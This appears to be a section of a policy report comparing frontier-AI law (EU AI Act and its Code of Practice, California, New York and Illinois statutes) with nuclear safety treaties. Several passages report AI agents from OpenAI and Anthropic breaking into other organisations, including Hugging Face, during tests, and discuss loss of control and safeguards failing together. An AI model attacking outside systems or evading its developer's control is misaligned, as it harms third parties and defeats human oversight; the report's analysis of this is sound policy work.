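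A penalty of withholding $200 million might bankrupt a small developer, and ministers who had praised the project would be reluctant to impose it. The contract could instead let the evaluators hold back part of a payment until the developer fixed the fault. Ministers who wanted to pay anyway would then have to overrule the evaluators openly. Similarly, construction contracts often require an architect or engineer to certify the work before the client pays.

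The governments would lose most of their influence after the last payment, although the model might remain in use for years. They could keep some influence by holding back part of the money until well after release, or by running the model on their own computers. But joint funding reaches only developers that want public money or computing power badly enough to accept the conditions, and a company with enough private investors can turn both down.

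## Binding law: the EU AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois

A developer can avoid the conditions attached to public money by refusing the money, but it has to obey the law wherever it does business. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties and the heaviest fines, which the European Commission has been able to impose since 2 August 2026.

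### Which models the EU duties cover

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category close to what other texts call frontier models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

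Engineers estimate the total number of training operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so each needed about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and would exceed the threshold.

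Computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can make a smaller model as capable as a larger one. The Commission can therefore classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can also change the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

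A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Developers plan the computation for a large training run in advance, so they will often have to notify the Commission before the run begins. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers of open-source models with systemic risk must also notify it while they are developing them.

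The main duties are in Article 55, of which RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the opening. In short, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people attack it
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's development
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyber attacks

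The second duty covers development, so it is the closest the Act comes to requiring safety by design for these models. But it does not specify which risks are too high or what a developer should change in response. The Commission left that detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

The Code is voluntary, but the duties it explains are binding. Under *Article 55*, a developer that does not follow the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Following the Code is an easier way to show compliance, though it is not conclusive proof.

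### The Code of Practice, step by step

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk. It contains ten commitments, the first of which is to write and implement a safety framework.

The framework must specify when in a model's lifecycle the developer will run quick tests, for example after a certain amount of training. It must also specify the safeguards needed at each level of risk and estimate when the developer's models will reach the next level. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If a developer learns on 1 March that the three-month training run it is starting that day will pass 10²⁵ operations, it must notify the Commission by 15 March and approve a framework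 by 12 April, shortly before the run's halfway point.

The developer then identifies the model's risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- help with large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

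It must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

The next step is to analyse the risks, partly by testing the model. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model. They may need a version with few or no safeguards, and may fine-tune it. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most tests, whereas earlier promises specified no length of time.

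Tests must also include open-ended work to find unexpected behaviour. This addresses a gap in the voluntary frameworks, since Stelling and colleagues had found that no company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. The requirement only partly answers the objection about unknown failures, because testers can explore a model only after some version of it exists.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The developer may skip this step if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that meets certain conditions, or if the developer searched early and found no one qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The first exception has a weakness, because any model released before the Code's publication can serve as the comparison, even without a full assessment, if the developer knows it well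 and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

After the analysis, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must define measurable risk levels based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests. Under Measure 4.2, it may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

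Under the Code, a developer that finds serious biological risk halfway through training has to deal with it before training continues. The developer still chooses what level of risk is acceptable but must justify that choice to the EU AI Office. Two developers could therefore set different limits for the same danger and both follow the Code.

The Code requires safeguards strong enough to resist attempts to remove them, given how the developer plans to release the model. Samwald and colleagues give filtering the training data as their first example, but also allow refusal training, output filters and limits on access. Users could remove those three if the model's weights were published, so only a developer that keeps its weights private could rely on them. If a model with published weights would otherwise give serious help with a biological weapon, the Code comes close to requiring the developer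 to filter the training data or use an equally durable safeguard, although this requirement is not explicit.

The chapter is much more specific about protecting weights than the British Code of Practice, which called for "proportionate protections". Developers must be able to withstand an attack by about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. They must keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt stored weights and isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves to outside systems. Developers need not protect weights that are less capable than a model anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from them. The chapter does not explicitly require protection against foreign intelligence services, but it covers "other expected threat actors", which surely include spies for the best models.

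Finally, the developer reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, explaining how it trained the model, why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report also includes random samples from the tests, so that the office can see what the model did. The office normally receives the report by the day of release, but may accept a shorter interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. It may therefore receive the full justification after the public has started using the model.

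Several of these steps apply too late to influence the design much. The table shows when each begins.

| Step | When it applies | Effect on design |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the condition | None directly, but the AI Office learns of the model |
| Framework | Within four weeks of notification | Sets test points and risk levels, often during training |
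| Quick tests | At points the developer chooses, throughout the lifecycle | Can reveal a problem while the design can still change |
| Full assessment | At least before release | Often too late to change the training |
| Decision to proceed | Before continuing development, release or use | Can stop training |
| Safety measures | Throughout the lifecycle | Data filtering is one option |
| Protection of weights | Throughout the lifecycle, until the developer publishes or deletes them | Requires secure design |
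| Model Report | Normally by release | Makes the developer explain its design |

The clearest design duties are to test during training, stop if the risk is unacceptable, and protect the weights. None of them specifies the training data or objective, which the Act leaves to the developer as long as the developer can defend the result.

### Models that are still in testing

The EU AI Act may not apply to the early steps in developing a model. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on that market.

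A strict reading of this would exclude a frontier model used only by its developer's staff. That reading is hard to reconcile with some of the Act's other provisions, because a developer must give notice of an unfinished model and Article 55 covers risks from development. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover the lifecycle of models.

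The two views are compatible for a model that its developer later sells in the EU. The company would have to assess the model's risks during training, and the AI Office could ask for the evidence later. The views conflict over a model that never reaches the market. The exclusion favours the developer in that case, since it is hard to see how a company is placing a model on the market if it doesn't plan to offer it to anyone.

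The dispute already bears on the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents this summer in which their agents broke into other organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. The Commission has a stronger case if the agents ran on a model already available to European customers than if the model was still unreleased.

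The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cyber security breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so if the Code's reporting rules applied, its first report would have been due by 25 July.

### Who has signed the Code

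Twenty-one companies had signed the whole Code by early September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta and Nvidia did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Of the twelve companies with safety frameworks in METR's count, seven signed the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other five, G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia, did not.

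The Code covers more of the industry than the Paris Call, which Amazon, Google and xAI did not sign. The law already applies to developers, and signing the Code spares them from having to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Paris Call offers no comparable benefit. Article 55 still applies to Meta and DeepSeek, which did not sign the Code, if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

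### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission used that year for technical talks with developers, and it still prefers to start with talks. If talks fail, it can demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Refusing the Commission access to a model is also grounds for a fine. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

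*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, gives the European Commission strong powers of access. The Commission can demand the source code, the weights and access to the computers that run the model. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer turn off records of what the Commission's testers do, so that the developer can't learn which tests to prepare for. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, after checking their business ties to the developer over at least the previous year.

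In an emergency, the Commission can stop a release before opening formal proceedings. It only has to find that the developer appears to have broken the Act and that there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. No voluntary text on frontier AI gives an outside body this kind of power. Using it against an American company's flagship model would probably cause a diplomatic dispute.

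So far the Commission has mostly asked for information, and it sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) dates them 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because he represents AI developers and saw the process from their side.

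The Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the earlier talks. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those contacted. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *Bot Mutiny*. Virkkunen announced this on or shortly before 14 October, but she was probably describing the August requests, because the subjects she listed match that first set. In September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The Commission is also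 building its own secure test environments.

There is no public sign of a fine or a forced withdrawal, but four months is a short time for a complicated investigation, so this is weak evidence about whether the Commission will use its powers. Its staffing is a better reason for doubt. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the number working on AI safety at 40. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can read framework documents but may struggle to test every new frontier model in the weeks around its release.

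Employees may make up for some of this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool through which people who work with model developers can report violations. If an engineer who had seen a failed test reported it, the AI Office would know what to investigate.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters would be subject to the EU's duties but not California's. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

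A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the dangers of internal use. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from specific causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

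The developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement is an advantage over the EU Act, whose application to internal models is uncertain. A developer that breaks the law, including by failing to follow its published framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

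A $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The fine alone would not persuade such a company to delay an important model. A lawsuit showing that it had broken its own safety promises might, because it would embarrass the company in front of customers and investors.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently caused neither. The attack would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could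 dispute whether that happened.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the text close to California's law and removed the ban, the provision that would have had the greatest effect.

Large developers in New York must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. This shorter deadline is an improvement on California's. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

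Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. This is a stronger check than California's law, which requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties. As with the White House Accord, the audits' value will depend on whether auditors look beyond the company's own procedures. Even if they don't, they would catch a developer that skipped a promised test, which outsiders have little chance of discovering now.

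### Whether federal law will override them

Congress could replace all three state laws with a national one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes a federal statute or a court decision, and Congress had passed no such statute by early October 2026. Even so, a developer that expects Congress to override a state law has less reason to invest in complying with it.

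A federal law could be at least as strong as the state laws. It could require testing before release and spare companies from sending similar reports to several states. California's law provides for part of this by allowing developers to meet its incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal one. A federal law would endanger safety if it banned state rules without replacing them.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

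Most of what companies promised in Seoul reappears in the EU Code and in SB 53, though often in a different strength.

| Promise in Seoul | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks across the lifecycle, including in training "as appropriate" | Quick tests throughout, full assessment before release | Describe and carry out the company's own assessments |
| Set risk thresholds | Measurable levels for the four compulsory risks | Describe how the company sets thresholds |
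| Keep risks within the thresholds | Safeguards that resist attack | Describe and apply the company's own safeguards |
| Do not develop or deploy if the risk stays too high | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | No general ban |
| Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Describe the use of outsiders |
| Publish a framework | Full text to the AI Office, a public summary where necessary | Publish it, with limited redactions |

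California is clearly stricter than the EU only in the last row, since its public can read the framework while Europeans may get only a summary. In other respects, SB 53 turns the Seoul commitments into law without adding much to them.

Critics can argue that these laws mostly make a developer write its own rules and follow them. On this view, the laws require almost the same things as voluntary texts and differ mainly in the consequences for a breach. This criticism is largely right about SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because a company with low standards can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

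SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, but the law lets developers change their frameworks, and even drop a pledge to pause, if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. In effect, the law adopts the escape clause from Seoul and adds a deadline.

The criticism is only half right about the EU. A developer under the Code may also rewrite its framework, and must explain the changes to the AI Office. But it can't change the Code's rule that it may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and that rule has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. The Code also has requirements on content: it names four risks, sets a minimum level of security, requires outside evaluation in most cases and gives deadlines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement yet of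 how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

Neither the EU nor the three states set a threshold for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Each developer sets its own, and in the EU it has to convince the AI Office that its threshold is acceptable. The office could gradually turn its judgements into a common standard if it rejects weak thresholds and explains why. However, it doesn't have to publish those decisions while it is still talking to a company, so other developers may not learn from them.

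Legal consequences can also make promises vaguer, because a company that risks a penalty for breaking a precise promise has a reason not to make one. California's law allows this because it asks developers to describe their approach without requiring thresholds that an outsider could measure. The Code largely prevents it by requiring measurable levels for the compulsory risks. On balance, a duty to follow one's own framework is still worth having, because it gives a court something to enforce and exposes companies that lie about safety to financial penalties. It would be worth much more with a minimum standard for what the framework must contain.

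### The case against the laws

The most common complaint about the Code is the cost of compliance. Developers under the Code have to run demanding tests, pay outside evaluators and keep detailed records for years. This work is often done by safety researchers who could be improving the next model. The burden may be greater for a smaller company that crosses the EU threshold than for Google.

Lawmakers can answer much of this criticism. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Code lets small companies report in less detail, and a developer need not repeat assessments that are still valid. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can also afford to test the model. The objection about researchers' time is harder to answer. The best response is for regulators to accept the same documents wherever their rules overlap.

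Some critics worry that the laws are too rigid for a field that changes every few months. The computing thresholds are the obvious weakness, since a more efficient method can produce a dangerous model that stays below them. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, while in California a state department may only recommend changes to the legislature. But most of the Code relies on phrases such as "state of the art", whose meaning changes as methods improve. As a result, developers can't be sure that last year's tests are still good enough.

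The EU Act's reach beyond Europe causes the sharpest political disagreement. According to the copy kept by ETO, an observatory that collects AI laws, the Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Most frontier developers are American, so European officials could delay a model that Americans built under American law. Europeans may also lose if companies release their best models late in Europe or not at all.

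Governments apply this principle to other imports. An American carmaker has to meet European safety rules to sell cars in Europe, and few people think this gives the EU control over the American car industry. The comparison fits less well for rules about training, because a company normally trains one model for the whole world. If the AI Office stopped a training run, American customers would be affected too. In practice, a developer could continue the run and keep the model out of the EU if it accepted the loss of business.

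That option also shows the limit of the EU's power. A model that its developer never sells in Europe can still attack a European hospital. Hugging Face, for example, was attacked by AI agents it had not asked for. The Act gives the Commission strong power over companies that want European customers but very little over others. Only the government of the country where a developer trains its models can regulate all of them, and for most frontier models that country is the United States or China.

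## Binding treaties: the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the Council of Europe convention on AI

The EU and the three American states can each bind companies within their jurisdiction, but they cannot oblige another government to pass similar laws, as a treaty can. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has included a duty on the design of nuclear plants since the 1990s, and its history shows how much such a duty achieves without penalties. The main treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, has not yet entered into force.

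### What the nuclear convention requires

A diplomatic conference in Vienna adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) eight years after the Chornobyl accident, and the convention took effect in October 1996. It covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, not military reactors or those on ships. According to the Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026), 97 countries and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had joined by April 2026. Thirty-seven of these parties had plants running, under construction or permanently shut. The United States, Russia and China are all parties.

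Article 18 deals with design and construction. Each country must "take the appropriate steps to ensure" that:

- a plant has several reliable levels of protection against a release of radioactive material, which engineers call defence in depth
- experience, testing or analysis has shown that its technology works
- people can operate it reliably and easily, given the mistakes that people make

In a typical reactor, solid fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material. The pellets sit inside metal tubes, the tubes inside a steel vessel, and the vessel inside a thick concrete building. If one barrier leaks, the next should still hold. In the engineers' ranking from the chemical industry, most of these barriers are guards, because the hazard is still there. Designers can therefore meet the best-known binding duty on design with guards, as long as they build in several from the start.

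The article contains no numbers. The preamble commits countries to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards", and national regulators supply the detail. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that the American regulator, for example, requires designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years per reactor. If the world's roughly 400 power reactors only just met that limit, there would be a meltdown somewhere about every 25 years. That may be too often, but because the limit is a number, people can debate whether it is strict enough.

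The convention requires countries to license nuclear plants, which lets them enforce Article 18. A company must have a plant's safety assessed before building it. Before the plant operates, tests must show that it matches its design and meets the safety requirements. Countries must prohibit running a plant without a licence, and their regulators must be able to inspect plants and suspend or revoke licences. Neither EU law nor the American state laws require a licence to train a frontier model.

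Each country must also have a regulator with enough authority, staff and money, and must keep the regulator's work effectively separate from that of any body that promotes nuclear energy. Japan had joined the convention, but its nuclear safety agency still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. Japan did not create a separate regulator until 2012. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites Juraku and Sugawara's finding that Japanese nuclear governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while serious problems persisted beneath formal compliance.

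### How countries check one another

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which its preamble calls an "incentive Convention", has no inspectors and no penalties. Countries that disagree about what it means must consult each other at a meeting. The main check is peer review. Before each review meeting, every country reports on how it has carried out its duties, and the others read the report and send written questions. Officials then discuss the reports in groups that mix countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. The convention requires a review meeting at least every three years, although the pandemic delayed one until 2023.

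For the April 2026 meeting, the parties submitted 5,481 written questions and received answers to all but 79. The groups identified 164 challenges for individual countries to work on and made 57 suggestions. Governments face far fewer detailed questions about safety under any other arrangement in this field, and the Paris Call has no review of this kind.

However, the number of questions is a poor measure of the quality of the answers. The Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2023) notes that some replies had no technical substance. Participation has also fallen. One country out of 80 failed to submit a report for the 2017 meeting, compared with 13 out of 98 in 2026. None of the 13 operates a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less. A similar review for frontier AI would depend mostly on the United States and China taking part, and could work even if many other countries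 did not.

The discussions are confidential, which may help officials speak openly but prevents the public from judging them. All the national reports became public for the first time after the 2017 meeting, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*. A country can still object to the publication of its report.

The parties also adopt their public summary by consensus, so any of them can block an awkward passage. In the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (EEAS, 2023), a group of countries regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect important discussions. The 2026 summary mentions that one party had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict but does not name Ukraine, whose Zaporizhzhia plant Russia occupies. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says the occupation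 prevents Ukraine's regulator from doing its job. The convention makes each country responsible for the plants under its jurisdiction and provides no remedy when another country takes one by force.

### The Swiss amendment

The earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima led to three meltdowns, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. In December 2013, Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), designers would have had to aim at preventing accidents and, if one happened, at "avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The original article already called for preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. The Swiss wanted to specify that the land around a plant should remain habitable even after an accident.

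The amendment's second sentence caused more difficulty because it applied the same objectives to existing plants. For example, engineers can include a core catcher, a structure beneath the reactor that holds molten fuel after a meltdown, in a new plant, but adding one under an old reactor is extremely hard. The amendment asked only for "appropriate" improvements, so it would not necessarily have required core catchers everywhere. It would still have given every regulator, and every critic of an old plant, a legal objective to cite.

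In April 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal within a year. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, met eight times to prepare for it. Before the conference, a Bloomberg article published by Swissinfo reported that American and Russian envoys were trying to derail the amendment, even though relations between the two countries were at a post-Cold War low over Ukraine. The United States generated more nuclear power than any other country, and Russia exported the most reactors. Bloomberg's sources were eight European and American diplomats who spoke anonymously because the talks were confidential.

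Opponents argued that the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2015). The convention's rules partly support this argument. If the 77 parties could not reach consensus, two-thirds of them (52) would have had to adopt the amendment, and three-quarters (58) would then have had to ratify it before it took effect. Even then it would have bound only the countries that ratified it, so the United States and Russia could have stayed out. Grossi warned that a "two tiered, two speed" system would be a clear loss.

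But slow ratification does not explain why a country would oppose the rule itself. A government that wanted the stricter objective could have voted for the amendment and followed it voluntarily while other parliaments debated. The cost of upgrading old plants is a more convincing explanation, though it is hard to prove because the talks were confidential.

The one-day conference took place on 9 February 2015. The parties concluded that they could not agree on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which Grossi had proposed as an alternative. The declaration is a political commitment, and its principles are meant to guide the parties "as appropriate", a phrase that also appears throughout the texts on frontier AI.

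The declaration is quite demanding about new plants, whose designers should aim to avoid radioactive releases that occur too early for people to take shelter or leave, or that are large enough to require long-term protective measures. For existing plants, countries should carry out regular assessments and make safety improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The convention already required reasonably practicable improvements to plants that existed when a country joined, so the declaration added least for existing plants, where the Swiss amendment would have been most expensive.

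In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, said that without the support of major nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result "a success for nuclear safety worldwide and a success for Switzerland". Both judgments are defensible, because Switzerland did not get the legal duty it wanted but every party accepted most of the principle behind it.

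### What the declaration changed

The Vienna Declaration has one advantage over the declarations on AI: it is tied to the convention's review process. The parties agreed to cover its principles in their national reports, starting with the next round, and to review one another's technical standards for meeting them. A country can ignore the declaration without breaking the law, but it has to explain itself to other countries' experts.

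The parties first reviewed the declaration in 2017. According to the *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (2017), most said their national rules already reflected its principles or would once they had a nuclear programme. A few reported technical problems with existing plants and a lack of guidance. The parties also disagreed about how much to discuss the declaration in future, and needed three extra sessions to reach consensus.

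By 2023, all but one of the countries with operating plants had confirmed in their reports that they reflected the principles. The remaining country explained at the meeting how it met them. In 2026, the parties wrote a single paragraph on the subject, stating that national reports "confirmed continued alignment".

All of these are governments' accounts of their own conduct. There seems to be no independent study showing that the declaration made any plant safer. An effect would be hard to isolate, since many countries had tested and upgraded their plants before 2015 in response to Fukushima. The EU had also made a very similar design objective legally binding on its members in July 2014. An IAEA commission found that the agency's safety requirements already reflected the technical parts of the declaration.

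There is good evidence of compliance with the declaration but little evidence of its effectiveness, as Kal Raustiala uses those terms. The declaration may still have prevented some backsliding, because a country that announced a weaker design standard would now face questions about it. That is a modest achievement for a text that replaced a legal duty, but most political declarations on AI have achieved less.

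### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. On 5 September 2024 it opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). Countries outside Europe can also join.

The Council of Europe convention requires each country to ensure that activities throughout the lifecycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its explanatory report counts planning and design as part of the lifecycle. Under Article 16, countries must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. These measures must take account of the severity and likelihood of harm, apply repeatedly over the lifecycle, and include monitoring and records. Where appropriate, they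 must require tests before first use and after significant changes.

These duties are binding, but each country decides how to meet them. The convention doesn't mention frontier models or the protection of model weights, and it sets no risk threshold. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten the right to life, so a government could reasonably treat this as a risk to manage. Another government could concentrate on biased hiring software and still comply. In Shaffer and Pollack's terms, the convention is high on obligation and low on precision.

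The Council of Europe convention also places lighter duties on private companies than on public authorities. A country must apply the convention in full to its public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, which include nearly all frontier developers in their ordinary business, it must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's main duties or by taking other appropriate measures. Each country must declare which option it has chosen.

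The choices in the first declarations differ widely. Norway will apply the main duties to private companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, so the convention will probably add little to what European law already requires of developers. It would still make the EU's commitment harder to withdraw, since repealing the Act without a replacement could breach the convention.

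The convention also does not cover national defence, and countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Governments may therefore exclude many of the uses of frontier models that most worry other governments.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the exception covers such a test, for example if the agents could reach people's private data. But a developer that considered its test environment secure would probably conclude beforehand that the convention did not apply.

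The Council of Europe convention on AI does not bind anyone yet. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed the EU and 20 countries as signatories, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least three member countries still have to ratify.

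The table applies the six questions to the two treaties and the Vienna Declaration.

| Question | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Vienna Declaration | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | 98 parties | Nobody legally | Parties that ratify, once it is in force |
| To do what? | Ensure layered, proven and manageable designs, and license plants | Design new plants to avoid large or early releases, and improve old ones | Manage AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
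| By what standard? | Principles that national regulators make specific | The same, taking IAEA standards into account | Measures that each party chooses |
| From when? | Before construction | Immediately, in 2015 | Not yet in force |
| Who checks? | National regulators and the other parties | The other parties, through national reports | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties |
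| What follows a breach? | Questions and criticism abroad, and penalties only under national law | Questions and criticism | Negotiation between parties, and remedies under national law |

### Applying the nuclear duty to a model

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies aren't closely similar, because finding out why a nuclear rule would fail for AI is also a lesson. The three duties in Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety are a good test of this.

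Defence in depth partly carries over from nuclear safety to AI. If a developer combined data filtering, refusal training and a screen on the model's answers, and each layer failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) stresses that such calculations assume independence. If every trick that defeats the refusal training also defeats the screen, the two count as one layer, and the figure becomes one in 100. Reactors can have the same problem. At Fukushima, one flood disabled most of the backup generators. Nuclear engineers can at least trace which systems share a basement or a power supply, but nobody has a comparable plan of a model's internals.

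The duty to use proven technology is harder to apply to frontier AI. Reactor designers work with a few basic designs and decades of operating records, and they agree on the main ways a core can overheat. A frontier model is new by definition, so it has no such record. A strict reading of the duty would forbid the next frontier model, while a loose one would permit any model that had passed some tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* acknowledges that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than today's, but still proposes that a project stop at a checkpoint if it cannot make a safety case.

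The Convention on Nuclear Safety's requirement for manageable operation is the one that applies best to AI. People need to be able to see what a reactor or a group of AI agents is doing and stop it. A regulator can test for this without knowing everything the system might do.

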